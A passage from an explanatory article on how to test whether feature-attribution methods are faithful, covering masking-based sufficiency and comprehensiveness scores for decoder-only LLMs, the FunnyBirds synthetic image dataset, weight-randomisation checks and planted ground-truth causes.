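This check is better than judging a test by how stable its rankings are. But it compares versions of one method, and a test could order them correctly while still favouring methods that fill removed regions the same way it does. Limiting how much is removed can also hide important features. If many patches show the same thing, removing a tenth of the image may not change the model's output, whichever patches the attribution selects.

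The fine-tuned copy is also a different model from the one in use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this objection by having people use the fine-tuned model itself. Its training on texts with masked words is similar to Counterfactual Training, but performance on complete texts didn't fall on any of 16 datasets. A statistical check confirmed that texts with mask tokens were no longer out-of-distribution for the model.

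### Keeping the same amount of text

Language models that generate text raise a further problem, which Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, try to correct. An existing test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, so a token with a score of 0.9 stays in nine samples out of ten. Otherwise the test sets the token's embedding to zero. Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move from those for the full text, and let $\Delta_0$ be the same distance when every embedding is zero. The test's version of sufficiency, for which higher is better, is

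$$\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}.$$

For comprehensiveness, the test removes tokens with a probability equal to their score and divides the resulting distance by $\Delta_0$.

An attribution that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text, which helps it on sufficiency even if its ranking is useless. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached a sufficiency of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and reached 0.089.

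Huang and Chan therefore raise all of an attribution's scores to the same power, chosen so that the new scores average a fixed target. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37, while their square roots, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, average 0.53. The order stays the same, but the test now keeps more words. They repeat the comparison for targets from 0.05 to 0.95.

After this correction, random scores came last on average sufficiency for both models tested, Llama and Mistral, but on comprehensiveness they still beat at least two of the eight real methods on each model. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness. On Llama, it would have come fourth of nine without one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 2.398. A score above 2 means that a partly blanked text changed the output more than twice as much as a completely blanked one, so it can't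 measure how much information is missing. Huang and Chan acknowledge that texts with zeroed embeddings may still differ from natural ones, so their correction equalises the amount removed but doesn't solve the replacement problem.

### Birds without beaks

In computer-generated pictures, designers can remove a feature without having to fill a gap. *FunnyBirds* (2023) is a collection of 50,500 such pictures, showing 50 invented bird species. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the software can draw the same scene without one of these parts. The new picture shows whatever was behind the part, so there is no grey patch whose outline reveals the part's shape. Every species has all five parts, so a bird without a beak can't be a normal member of another species. If the classifier also trains on incomplete birds, these pictures resemble its training data too.

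The change in output when a part disappears shows how much the classifier depends on that part, so researchers can compare attributions with that change. Like occlusion, however, this comparison misses parts that can substitute for each other.

A method that misjudges the five clearly separate parts of an artificial bird is unlikely to do well on photographs with fur, shadows and overlapping objects. Success is probably a weaker guide to performance on photographs, where evidence can be spread over a texture or come from the background. Classifiers trained on FunnyBirds learned to ignore distracting objects, so the dataset is a poor test of whether an attribution can reveal reliance on snow. Testing on FunnyBirds also requires a classifier trained on its artificial birds, so the results don't directly apply to a classifier already in use. LIBERTy's artificial texts have the same limitation.

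### Checks that remove nothing

A few checks don't require removing features. One is to replace the model's weights with random numbers and see whether the attribution map changes. Trędowicz and colleagues did this for four methods on one video dataset, and the correlation between the maps before and after was at most 0.06. Such a low correlation shows that a method's maps depend on the model's weights, but they can still be wrong.

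Researchers can also compare attributions with boxes that people drew around the relevant objects. In the same study, a map that always marked the centre of the frame hit a box in 70% of frames, as often as integrated gradients did. Even perfect agreement with the boxes would show only that an attribution is plausible.

Planting a known cause gives stronger evidence, because the researchers know the correct answer from how they built the example. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions that hijacked a model's response, and Ribeiro and colleagues used classifiers limited to ten known words. But this method tests only the kinds of cause that somebody thought to plant, and real shortcuts may be harder to find.

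One can also test an explanation by using it to predict how a model will respond to ordinary new inputs, such as the photographs of other food on round plates suggested earlier. Other food differs from pizza in more than one way, so a few correct labels wouldn't refute the idea that the network relies on the plate. But if the network labels nearly all such photographs correctly, a round plate alone is not enough to make it label a photograph as pizza.
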